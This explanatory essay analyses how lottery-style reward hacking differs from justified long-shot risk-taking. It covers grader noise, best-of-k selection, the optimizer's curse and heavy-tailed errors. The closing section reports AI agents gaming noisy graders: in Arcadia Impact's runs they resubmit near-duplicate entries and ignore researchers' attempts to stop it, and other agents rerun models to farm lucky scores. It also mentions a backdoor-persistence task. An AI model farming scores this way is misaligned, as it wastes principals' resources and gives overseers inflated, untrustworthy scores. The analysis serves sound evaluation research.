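# Telling lottery-style reward hacking from justified risk-taking in AI systems

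## Why can a good gamble and a cheat look the same?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score by exploiting a gap between the score and what people wanted it to track. In the familiar examples, the system finds a loophole and uses it every time. Other systems fail on almost every attempt but now and then score very highly. Such a system may be taking long shots at something valuable, or it may be benefiting from occasional grading mistakes. The two are easy to confuse because they can have exactly the same scores. Anyone who confuses them will either shut down useful work or reward worthless work.

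The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the AI does the task. A *policy* is the rule, learned or chosen, that determines what the system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. A *grader* gives each attempt a number, the *score*. The grader may be a test suite, a measurement, a reward model (a program that imitates human ratings), another AI acting as judge, or a person. *True value* is how good the outcome is for the principal, whatever its score. A chemical company that wants a better battery material can't directly measure how good a result is for the company, so it uses a number that should go up when things go well. Researchers call this number a *proxy*.

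Since an attempt can turn out in more than one way, it takes at least two numbers to describe how a policy does. The *expected value* is the average over many attempts: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The *variance* measures spread: take each result's distance from that average, square it, and average the squares. Suppose a policy scores 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Then

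expected score = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

variance = 0.01 × (100 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0 − 1)² = 98.01 + 0.99 = 99

A policy that scores exactly 1 every time has the same expected score and zero variance. The one-in-a-hundred policy is *lottery-style*, meaning that its total score depends mostly (here, entirely) on rare, very high results. Such policies may need many attempts before they win. This one has a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of no wins in a hundred attempts.

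### What counts as reward hacking

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes reward hacking as the pursuit of an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the behaviour people intended. It arises because nearly everything AI developers measure is a proxy, such as user ratings for helpful conversation or passing unit tests for working code. A system can reward hack without scheming. In the early cases, Rogero notes, simple algorithms came upon the behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it because it scored well.

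*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the system is often optimising its objective exactly as written, and sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items and never completes the course. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, as when a simulated body that should be learning to walk exploits a simulator bug to slide along the ground. The first calls for rewriting the reward and the second for fixing the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together make up the task.

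Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. In the reward-hacking benchmark on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs as of December 2026 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for the worst performer, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also depend on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found rates of roughly 10% and 30% respectively on another. Gray Swan's figures include every kind of cheating and don't count lottery-style behaviour separately.

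All of these descriptions lean on the word "intended", and people can argue about what anyone intended. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition, which replaces intention with a comparison of averages. Write J_score(π) for the expected total score of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its expected total true value. The score is *hackable* as a proxy for true value if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

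J_score(π) < J_score(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So a switch from π to π′ raises the expected score and lowers the expected true value. One such pair is enough.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner cares equally about all three. If the robot scores a point only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). If it scores a point each for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another but is worth less.

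That result holds only while the robot makes fixed choices. Suppose instead that it acts at random, cleaning the attic six times in ten and otherwise doing nothing. Its average score and average true value are both 0.6. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. The random robot has the higher score but the lower true value, so the proxy that looked safe is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a score is unhackable only if it is the same for every policy or ranks every policy exactly as true value does.

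The reason is easiest to see for systems that can pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose that score and true value agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A system can mix the two by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one the rest of the time. Any other policy will have the same expected score as one such mixture and the same true value as one such mixture. If a policy matches the 60% mixture on score but the 40% mixture on true value, then the 50% mixture has a lower score than that policy but a higher true value, which is the forbidden reversal. Ruling out reversals for every policy requires each policy to match the same mixture on both measures, so score and true value must rank all policies identically.

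The formula contains only expected values, so variance counts neither for nor against a policy, and a lottery-style policy is equivalent to a steady one with the same averages. Hackability is also a property of the pairing of a score with true value, not of any particular agent. Since nearly every grader is hackable in this sense, learning that a given grader is hackable tells us very little about the agent being graded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that the label does not settle whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because a reversal counts even when it involves a policy that no training run would reach, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

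### Three agents with one record

Suppose the chemical company has three AI agents look for a better battery material. An AI judge reads the report on each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 based on how much the new recipe improves on the current one.

The *discovery agent* tries unusual recipes. Ninety-nine in a hundred fail, the agent reports that they failed, and the judge gives them 0. The one that works scores 100 and is worth 100 to the company.

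The *misfire agent* never has a working recipe, but it claims a breakthrough in every report. The judge gives 99 of every 100 reports a score of 0 and mistakenly gives the other a score of 100.

The *hidden-cost agent* finds working recipes as often as the discovery agent, but each of its failures ruins laboratory equipment worth 3 on the same scale. Another department pays for the repairs, and nobody deducts the cost from the score.

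For comparison, a *steady agent* makes a small real improvement on every attempt, worth 0.5 and scored at 0.5. The hidden-cost agent's average true value is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97.

| Agent | Average score | Variance of score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Misfire | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Hidden-cost | 1 | 99 | −1.97 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A manager who sees only scores will prefer any of the three gamblers to the steady agent, and will be right about one of them. More scores will not help, because all three gamblers generate scores by the same odds. If the company has 300 scores, the probability that exactly two are 100s is about 22% for the discovery agent, the misfire agent and the hidden-cost agent alike. Seeing that result therefore gives the manager no reason to think any one of the three more likely than before. A million scores would give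 a very precise estimate of the one-in-a-hundred rate but still no information about the last column of the table. The same is true of anything computed from the scores, including the best result, the spread and the length of the losing streaks.

Given the last column, the formal definition works well enough. Replacing the steady agent with the discovery agent raises both average score and average true value. Replacing it with the misfire agent doubles the score but lowers true value from 0.5 to 0, and replacing it with the hidden-cost agent lowers true value below zero. These last two replacements are reversals of the kind that Skalse and colleagues describe. They make the judge's score hackable for the whole group, including the discovery agent, which has done nothing wrong.

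The choice of comparison matters. Compared with an idle agent that scores 0 and is worth 0, the misfire agent raises the score to 1 but leaves true value unchanged. Nothing has reversed, so this comparison alone does not meet the formal definition. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition that includes a comparison. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets it out, a proxy that correlates with true value is hackable if the policy that does best on the proxy has a lower expected true value than some reference policy. This definition is less strict and arguably closer to what people worry about, but with the idle agent as the reference, it does not cover the misfire agent either. Most people would still say that the company is paying for nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) allows for such cases. It treats a rising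 score combined with a fall in independently assessed performance as a working sign that optimisation has gone too far, but warns that the sign is incomplete, since an exploit can also raise the score and leave quality unchanged.

That paper also defines a simpler quantity, the expected score minus the expected true value. This gap is 0 for the discovery agent, 1 for the misfire agent, and 2.97 for the hidden-cost agent, which is the order most people would choose. But the gap is meaningful only when score and true value share a scale, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out. A made-up example can assume a common scale. A real company would have to discover that a furnace had been ruined and then work out how many of the judge's points the damage was worth.

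### Move 37 and the flipped block

Researchers ran into a version of this difficulty before anyone had a formal definition. In April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Specification gaming*, an essay named for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They had collected around 60 examples, and the essay compared one of them with a celebrated success.

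In a Lego-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Picking up a block and placing it on another is fairly difficult. The agent instead turned the red block over, which left its bottom face pointing upwards, and collected the reward. DeepMind's program AlphaGo succeeded with move 37 in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

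The flipped block and move 37 were both unexpected, and both did well by the measure being used. Krakovna and colleagues placed them towards opposite ends of a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and wrote that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". On their account, a solution's place on the spectrum depends on how correctly the designers specified the task, and solutions at both ends may be equally ingenious. They even count the flipped block as a good sign for someone who is only developing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

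The 2020 remark was about surprise, while the problem of the three agents is about luck. The agent had learned the flip as its way of doing the task and was not waiting for a one-in-a-hundred result. But the two problems have a similar source. In Go, the rules settle who has won, and a program that wins has done what its makers wanted, so a baffling move needs no further defence once the program has won. The height of a block's bottom face was a less reliable measure of success, because the agent could raise it by flipping the block instead of stacking it.

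Two years later, the definition by Skalse and colleagues supplied an objective criterion of a sort, but it takes the true value as given. The true value is easy to establish for the Lego block, since anyone who looks at the table can see that there is no stack. For the battery material, somebody has to make the recipe again, have the judge grade the same report a second time to see whether the luck was in the grading or in the chemistry, and find the repair bills.

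## Does the variance come from the grader or from the task?

A quick way to tell the discovery agent from the misfire agent is to have the judge grade each winning report again. The discovery agent's recipe works, so a judge that recognises working recipes will give its report 100 again. If the misfire agent's 100 came from an error that the judge has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of making at each grading, its report will almost certainly score 0 this time. Both the work and the grading change from one report to the next, but regrading keeps the work fixed, so any change in the score comes from the grading.

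To see what regrading measures, write the score of an attempt as

score = true value + error

*Task variance*, or T, is the variation in true value between attempts, from chance in the world or in the work itself. *Grader noise* is the variation in the score when the judge grades the same output again, and N is its variance. As long as the errors are unrelated to true value, the two parts add up:

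variance of score = T + N

The discovery agent and the misfire agent both have a score variance of 99. All of the discovery agent's variance is T, and all of the misfire agent's is N.

### How much of a high score is real?

Usually T and N are both above zero, and a high score is partly merit and partly luck. The split is easy to work out when true value and noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and the noise averages zero. Let μ be the average true value, which is then also the average score. Pick a fraction r and consider

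remainder = (true value − μ) − r × (score − μ)

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. True value has covariance T with the score, and the score has covariance T + N with itself, so the remainder has covariance T − r(T + N) with the score. That is zero when r = T / (T + N). Normal quantities of this kind are independent if their covariance is zero, so at this value of r the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

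expected true value, given the score = μ + T / (T + N) × (score − μ)

When an attempt scores above average, the real share of the excess is the task variance (T) divided by the total variance (T plus the noise variance, N). Suppose attempts are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 points. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 5, T and N are both 25 and the real share is a half, so an attempt that scores 70 is worth 60 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, N is 100 and the real share drops to a fifth, so an attempt that scores 70 is worth 54 on average.

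### Measuring the two parts

One way to estimate N is to grade one output many times and take the variance of the scores. Another is to grade many outputs twice each, since the difference between two gradings of the same output has variance 2N. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports on one model that marked 435 students' exams four times each. The difference between two markings had a standard deviation of 1.14 points out of 40, so the noise in a single marking had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Other judges are much less steady. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two judges on close comparisons and found that they went against their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time.

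Estimating T requires repeating the attempt as well as the grading. Suppose the chemical company collects 20 reports and has the judge grade each one four times. The average variance among the four scores for a report is 24, so N is about 24. The 20 report averages have a variance of 31. Averaging four gradings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so about 6 of that 31 is noise and T is about 25. Real differences between reports then account for 25/49, or about half, of the variance in a single score.

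Repeating the attempt without regrading does not show whether the variance comes from the grader or the task, and the literature on testing AI systems can be misleading here. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in a model's test results into variance between questions and variance between answers to the same question. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar split for agents that repeat the same tasks, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses one to work out how many runs it takes to compare agent set-ups reliably. To measure how good an agent is on average, one can treat all run-to-run variation as noise and average it out. But a long shot that succeeds is also run-to-run variation, so these analyses would count both the discovery agent's one success in a hundred and the misfire agent's one lucky grade as inconsistency.

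When wins are rare, the company should also make sure to regrade the winning reports. If it picks one of the misfire agent's reports at random and has the judge grade it four times, it will see four zeros 96% of the time and may conclude that the grader has no noise.

### When does noise pay?

If the grader's errors average zero for every output, and every score counts equally, the errors don't change an agent's expected score. For example, if an agent submits one report sixteen times and receives the average of the sixteen scores, its expected score is exactly what the report is worth.

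This rule does not cover the misfire agent, whose worthless reports score 1 on average, because the errors in its scores do not average zero. On a scale that starts at 0, a judge can overrate worthless work but cannot underrate it. If a judge's impressions of worthless reports are negative as often as positive, with a standard deviation of 5, and the judge records every negative impression as 0, the recorded scores will average about 2.

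Any rule that treats good luck and bad luck differently can have this effect. If the pass mark is 70, a piece of work worth 60 never passes with an exact grader. With noise of 5 points it passes 2.3% of the time, and if the agent may submit it sixteen times and needs to pass only once, its chance rises to 31%. The same noise makes work worth 80 fail 2.3% of the time on a single submission. Noise also helps weak entrants and hurts strong ones when work is ranked. An entrant worth 50 never beats a rival that reliably scores 55 if the grader is exact, but it wins 16% of the time with noise of 5 points and 31% of the time with noise of 10.

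### The best of sixteen

The most common rule of this kind is *best-of-k*, which keeps only the highest-scoring of k attempts. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of sixteen is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that gain reflects better work depends on whether the scores vary because of the grader or because of the task.

| What the sixteen scores are | Rise in top score | Rise in true value |
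|---|---|---|
| One output graded sixteen times, noise of 5 points | 8.8 | 0 |
| Sixteen outputs, quality spread of 5 points, exact grader | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Sixteen outputs, quality spread of 5 points, noise of 5 points | 12.5 | 6.2 |

In the top row the agent is *lottery-farming*, which means submitting the same or nearly the same work repeatedly until a noisy grader gives it a high score. In the middle row it is searching honestly, and picking the best of its attempts is good practice. The scores look alike in both cases.

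In the bottom row, the variances add to 50, so the scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 and the rise is 1.77 times that, or 12.5 points. Half of this rise is real, by the formula above. Compared with the exact grader, the noisy grader scores the winner 3.7 points higher, but the winner is actually 2.6 points worse because the noise sometimes puts a lucky attempt ahead of a better one.

Grading the winner again distinguishes variance in the grader from variance in the task. The new score wasn't used to choose the winner, so on average it equals the winner's true value. The average drop from the first score is 8.8 points for the lottery-farmer, zero for the searcher with an exact grader, and about 6.2 points when both kinds of variance are present.

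If the company only wants to find good work, and new attempts cost nothing extra, it does better in this example to grade many attempts once than to grade fewer attempts repeatedly. Sixteen outputs graded once each give a real gain of 6.2 points, compared with 4.6 for four outputs graded four times each. A noisy grader can still be a good way to choose among many different attempts, although its top score is a poor estimate of the chosen output's quality.

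### The optimizer's curse

The attempt with the highest noisy score tends to be worse than its score suggests. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person who picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

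The general argument does not require normal distributions. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its own true value.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. At two it is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07, with the right option chosen 98% of the time. A breakthrough whose lead is large relative to the noise therefore needs very little discounting. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced published numbers that a faulty simulation had made much too small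 (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example).

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the evaluator estimates how true values are spread before looking at the scores. The evaluator then combines this estimate (the *prior*) with each score, giving noisier scores less weight, and ranks by the result. For normal distributions, this is the same real-share formula as before. It lowers high scores, but it can change their order only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, the earlier group of attempts had an average of 50 and a quality spread of 5. In that group, an attempt that scores 58 from a grader with noise of 2 points has an expected true value of 56.9, while one that scores 65 from a grader with noise of 10 points has an expected true value of 53.

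Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the right prior is far from obvious. For lottery-style policies, I think most of the difficulty is in choosing the prior, and the calculation is easy.

A normal curve fitted to ninety-nine failures would have almost no spread, so the company would dismiss the discovery agent's 100 as a fluke. The prior has to assign some probability to rare large successes, and deciding how much requires a judgement about chemistry.

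### When the errors have heavy tails

Normal distributions thin out quickly. Fewer than 1% of results more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. A *heavy-tailed* distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for example, 51% of the results above 4 are also above 5. When errors are heavy-tailed, the share of a high score that is real rather than error is no longer constant, and more searching can make the outcome worse.

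Suppose that true values have a spread of 5 points and the grader is exact, except that once in a thousand gradings it adds an error of more than 100 points, often thousands. An attempt that gets such an error wins, though its true value is no better than average. Picking the top-scoring of 16 attempts raises true value by about 8.7 points, nearly as much as with an exact grader, and picking from 100 raises it by 11.3. But picking from 1,000 raises it by only about 6, because there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt got a large error. Picking from 10,000 raises it by almost nothing.

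Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They keep only the attempts that score above some threshold and study how the average true value of those attempts changes as the threshold rises, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of all attempts. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

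If the roles of error and true value are swapped in the heavy-tailed theorem, it shows that when true value has a much heavier tail than error, an extreme score comes almost entirely from true value. Long shots at discovery therefore make sense in a field with occasional enormous breakthroughs and a grader that makes only modest mistakes.

As a safeguard, developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, averaged over the new policy's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues also found that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

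For example, the original policy's scores might exceed x with probability 1/x³. One new policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A second policy raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000. Its average score rises by the same amount, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the high scores are errors, the second policy is a lottery-style policy no better than the original, and someone who watched a thousand of its attempts would probably see nothing odd.

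This part of the proof does not need independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely let both the score and the KL divergence grow, which might still produce real gains. Capping the score removes the problem but can create another. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue huge profits or avoid huge losses.

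Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models of the time, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence above 13. These results are reassuring about those two models on those inputs, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

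In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily, and prove that this penalty limits how far scores can inflate. The result covers tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), where θ is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for a heavy tail, but not power laws such as 1/x³. For best-of-k, the limit on the gain grows roughly as (log k)^(1/θ). Going from 16 attempts to 256 doubles the logarithm, so the limit grows by a factor of 1.4 if θ is 2 and 4 if θ is a half. When they trained a small language model on reward-model scores made artificially heavy-tailed, the Rényi penalty kept the scores in closer agreement with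 a stronger reward model's than the KL penalty did.

### When the grader repeats its mistakes

A serious objection is that real graders often make the same error every time. A judge may always overrate long reports, or always accept a particular fabricated chart as real. The same judge will repeat the error when it grades the output again, so regrading does not detect the error and averaging the grades does not remove it.

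In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the size of these errors using twelve AI judges that each graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeat gradings by the same judge for 7.8%. Another 16.7% came from some judges being harsher overall, and 14.3% from particular judges consistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than expected. Together with a further 1% from judges being harsher or more lenient on particular essay questions, the errors that persist across regradings had about four times the variance of those that averaging would remove. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated grading makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

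Even the 56.7% is only what the judges agreed on, and they could all be wrong in the same way. Their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, though the human scores were imperfect too. Much of the regrading noise also came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature at zero, one judge gave identical scores every time. That made N zero, as it would be for a perfect grader, but changing the temperature barely altered how harsh any of the judges were.

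A uniformly harsh judge does no damage to a ranking, because it lowers every score alike. Errors that depend on the work are more dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. If B is the variance of the error and C its covariance with true value, the real share for normal distributions becomes

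(T + C) / (T + B + 2C)

The proof covers cases where true value varies more than the error, but the formula holds for jointly normal quantities in general. With T = 9, B = 25 and C = −12, it gives −0.3, so an attempt that scores 10 points above average is worth 3 points less than average. This could happen if agents with no results wrote the most persuasive reports.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors go with low true value, so selecting ever higher scores drives true value down to its minimum. True value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail is no protection when the error and the true value are not independent.

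Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can limit how good the selected work is. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exact about very good and very bad work, but its scores for mediocre work, meaning anything within one point of average, have noise with a standard deviation of 2. Mediocre work scores above 5 more than ten thousand times as often as excellent work. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the work that passes levels off at 1, the top of the noisy range. If all work had equal noise, it would rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the mediocre work needs the least luck to pass, so it eventually makes up almost all the work that passes.) Making a grader more accurate only about excellent work can therefore make its top scores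 less trustworthy.

Some evidence suggests that dependence between a reward model's errors and the true value matters in practice. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually made the true outcome worse. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suspect that the errors were not independent.

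The objection limits what regrading can prove, but regrading is still worth doing. A win that disappears when the same judge regrades it was probably noise. If the win survives, the next step is to change whatever might be producing a consistent mistake, by using a different judge, rewording the instructions, or having another laboratory make the recipe. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows the same order, first checking that a judge is consistent when the prompt changes and only then comparing it with people. Comparison with people helps up to a point. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average harshness, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160 on a 1,000-point scale, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays.

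Regrading would not help with the hidden-cost agent. The score for each failure is wrong because it leaves out the ruined equipment, and a second judge with the same reports would leave it out too.

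## Do AI agents exploit noisy graders?

Some AI agents deliberately exploit noisy graders. In several experiments from 2026, agents worked out that their scores depended partly on luck, wrote this in their notes, and resubmitted the same work hoping for a higher score. In other experiments, no one tried to exploit the grader, but scores still came out too high because the procedure kept the highest-scoring attempt. After an honest search, the principal can correct the score by measuring the winning attempt again, but an agent that exploits the noise also wastes time on work of no value.

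### Arcadia Impact's research runs

The most detailed account of farming is Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), which describes three projects in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. For each project, the researchers gave a task to four to six agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agents submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and could read one another's submissions. A grader scored every submission on data the agents could not see, and a leaderboard ranked the scores. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

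The workers couldn't see the data behind the hidden measure, which Arcadia Impact calls a held-out metric, but they got a score back for every submission and could use it to decide what to submit next. Strictly, a held-out evaluation requires data that played no part in choosing the work, and after a few dozen rounds the metric no longer met that requirement.

In the first project, the workers had to teach a model to fill in the missing members of made-up bundles of associations (such as red, dog and triangle) without making the model less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well. But one worker had decided that the metric was "noise-dominated" among its best set-ups and had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row.

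The researchers found this through check-ins, in which they copy a worker's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without competition. This worker replied that it was treating its set-ups as independent draws because "the finalist takes my maximum", and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier. Its reasoning was sound, since a best-of-k rule rewards extra draws. Check-ins are weak evidence about motives, because a model can lie and the second question is leading, but here the string of near-duplicates fits the worker's answer. Arcadia Impact judged that the farming and some other minor cheating had not harmed the run as a whole.

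The third project went much worse. The workers had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who use it, and AI judges scored the drafts. The researchers hoped the workers would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The workers had discovered almost immediately that the judging was noisy (one noted that the same content had scored 5.75 and 3.0), and all of them ended up resubmitting the same text until it set a new high score.

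The researchers tried three times to stop the resubmitting. First they left comments telling the workers to try new things. The workers made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement, and went back to resubmitting. Then the researchers changed the scoring weights. The workers worked out that half of the score now came from an AI debater, ran practice debates on models of their own, concluded that this half was noisy too, and went back to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers gave the workers a version of the post that one of the researchers had been writing independently. The workers submitted it and dropped it when it did not score highly.

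The later comments conflicted with the original prompt, which had told the workers to maximise the score, so ignoring the comments was not plain disobedience. As Arcadia Impact points out, the workers gave priority to the first instruction. What happened to the researcher's draft also suggests that the judges were not rewarding what the researchers wanted, so even a worker that never farmed would have had little reason to build on that draft.

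Arcadia Impact cautions that the prompt fixed the conclusion in advance and called for arguments on only one side, which may have led the workers to infer that misrepresenting results was acceptable. That could explain some of what happened in the third project, but not the farming in the first, where the task had no such slant.

The researchers then reran the blog-post project without interventions. They replaced Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of workers, and extended the run from six hours to 16. The workers farmed again, and one described resubmitting an identical copy of an earlier entry as a "near-zero-downside probe". Some workers also did real research. One that restarted with an empty context stopped resubmitting its rivals' entries and gathered data from a research forum instead, and others brought in outside AI models to test their claims. One of these workers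 then lost first place on the leaderboard and immediately went back to chasing the score.

The second project was by far the most successful, and the only one in which the workers could not raise their scores. They had to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, and make it survive further training. Submissions reached the top of the scale at once (the metric was *saturated*), so the workers designed harder tests of their own, improved their methods against those tests, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A rerun with one fewer worker went much the same way.

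Arcadia Impact interprets the result to mean that workers who could no longer pursue the letter of the task were free to pursue its spirit. A simpler explanation is that resubmitting cannot improve a score already at its maximum. The three projects also differed in subject and type of grader, so comparing them cannot show how much the saturated metric contributed.

### How much noise is there to farm?

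The blog-post judges were not unusually erratic. In Yagubyan's study, two judges each compared the same pairs of answers 50 times. They went against their own most common verdict 13.6% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by question. A judge gave the same verdict every time on about three in ten questions, and departed from its most common verdict in more than a fifth of the trials on another 28%. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because a tie counted as a third verdict.

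The judges also scored answers separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and 44.7% of the variance in those scores was noise between repeat gradings of the same answer. This noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. An agent could therefore easily gain more from a lucky regrading than from replacing one answer with the other.

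Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, but the verdict on one question still flipped half the time. Yagubyan tested only 29 questions, used two older judges, both from OpenAI, and deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Judges should be steadier when one answer is clearly better. However, the workers in Arcadia Impact's blog-post project submitted drafts that differed only in wording, and a judge's noise matters most in such cases.

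### How common is deliberate farming?

The rate was much lower in a much larger set of runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work, including their reasoning, and a second model reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of those (1.6% of all methods), an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the attempt was "the rational move".

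Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became the method that Chen and colleagues reported for any fault.

These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that farmed persistently in Arcadia Impact's rerun, so the set-up must matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues gave each method about half an hour of training, whereas a worker could resubmit a blog post with almost no effort. A monitor had to approve the code before each method ran, and the score combined several benchmarks, so a lucky result on one counted for less. Any of these differences could have discouraged farming, but the experiment did not vary them separately. The 1.6% also covers only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

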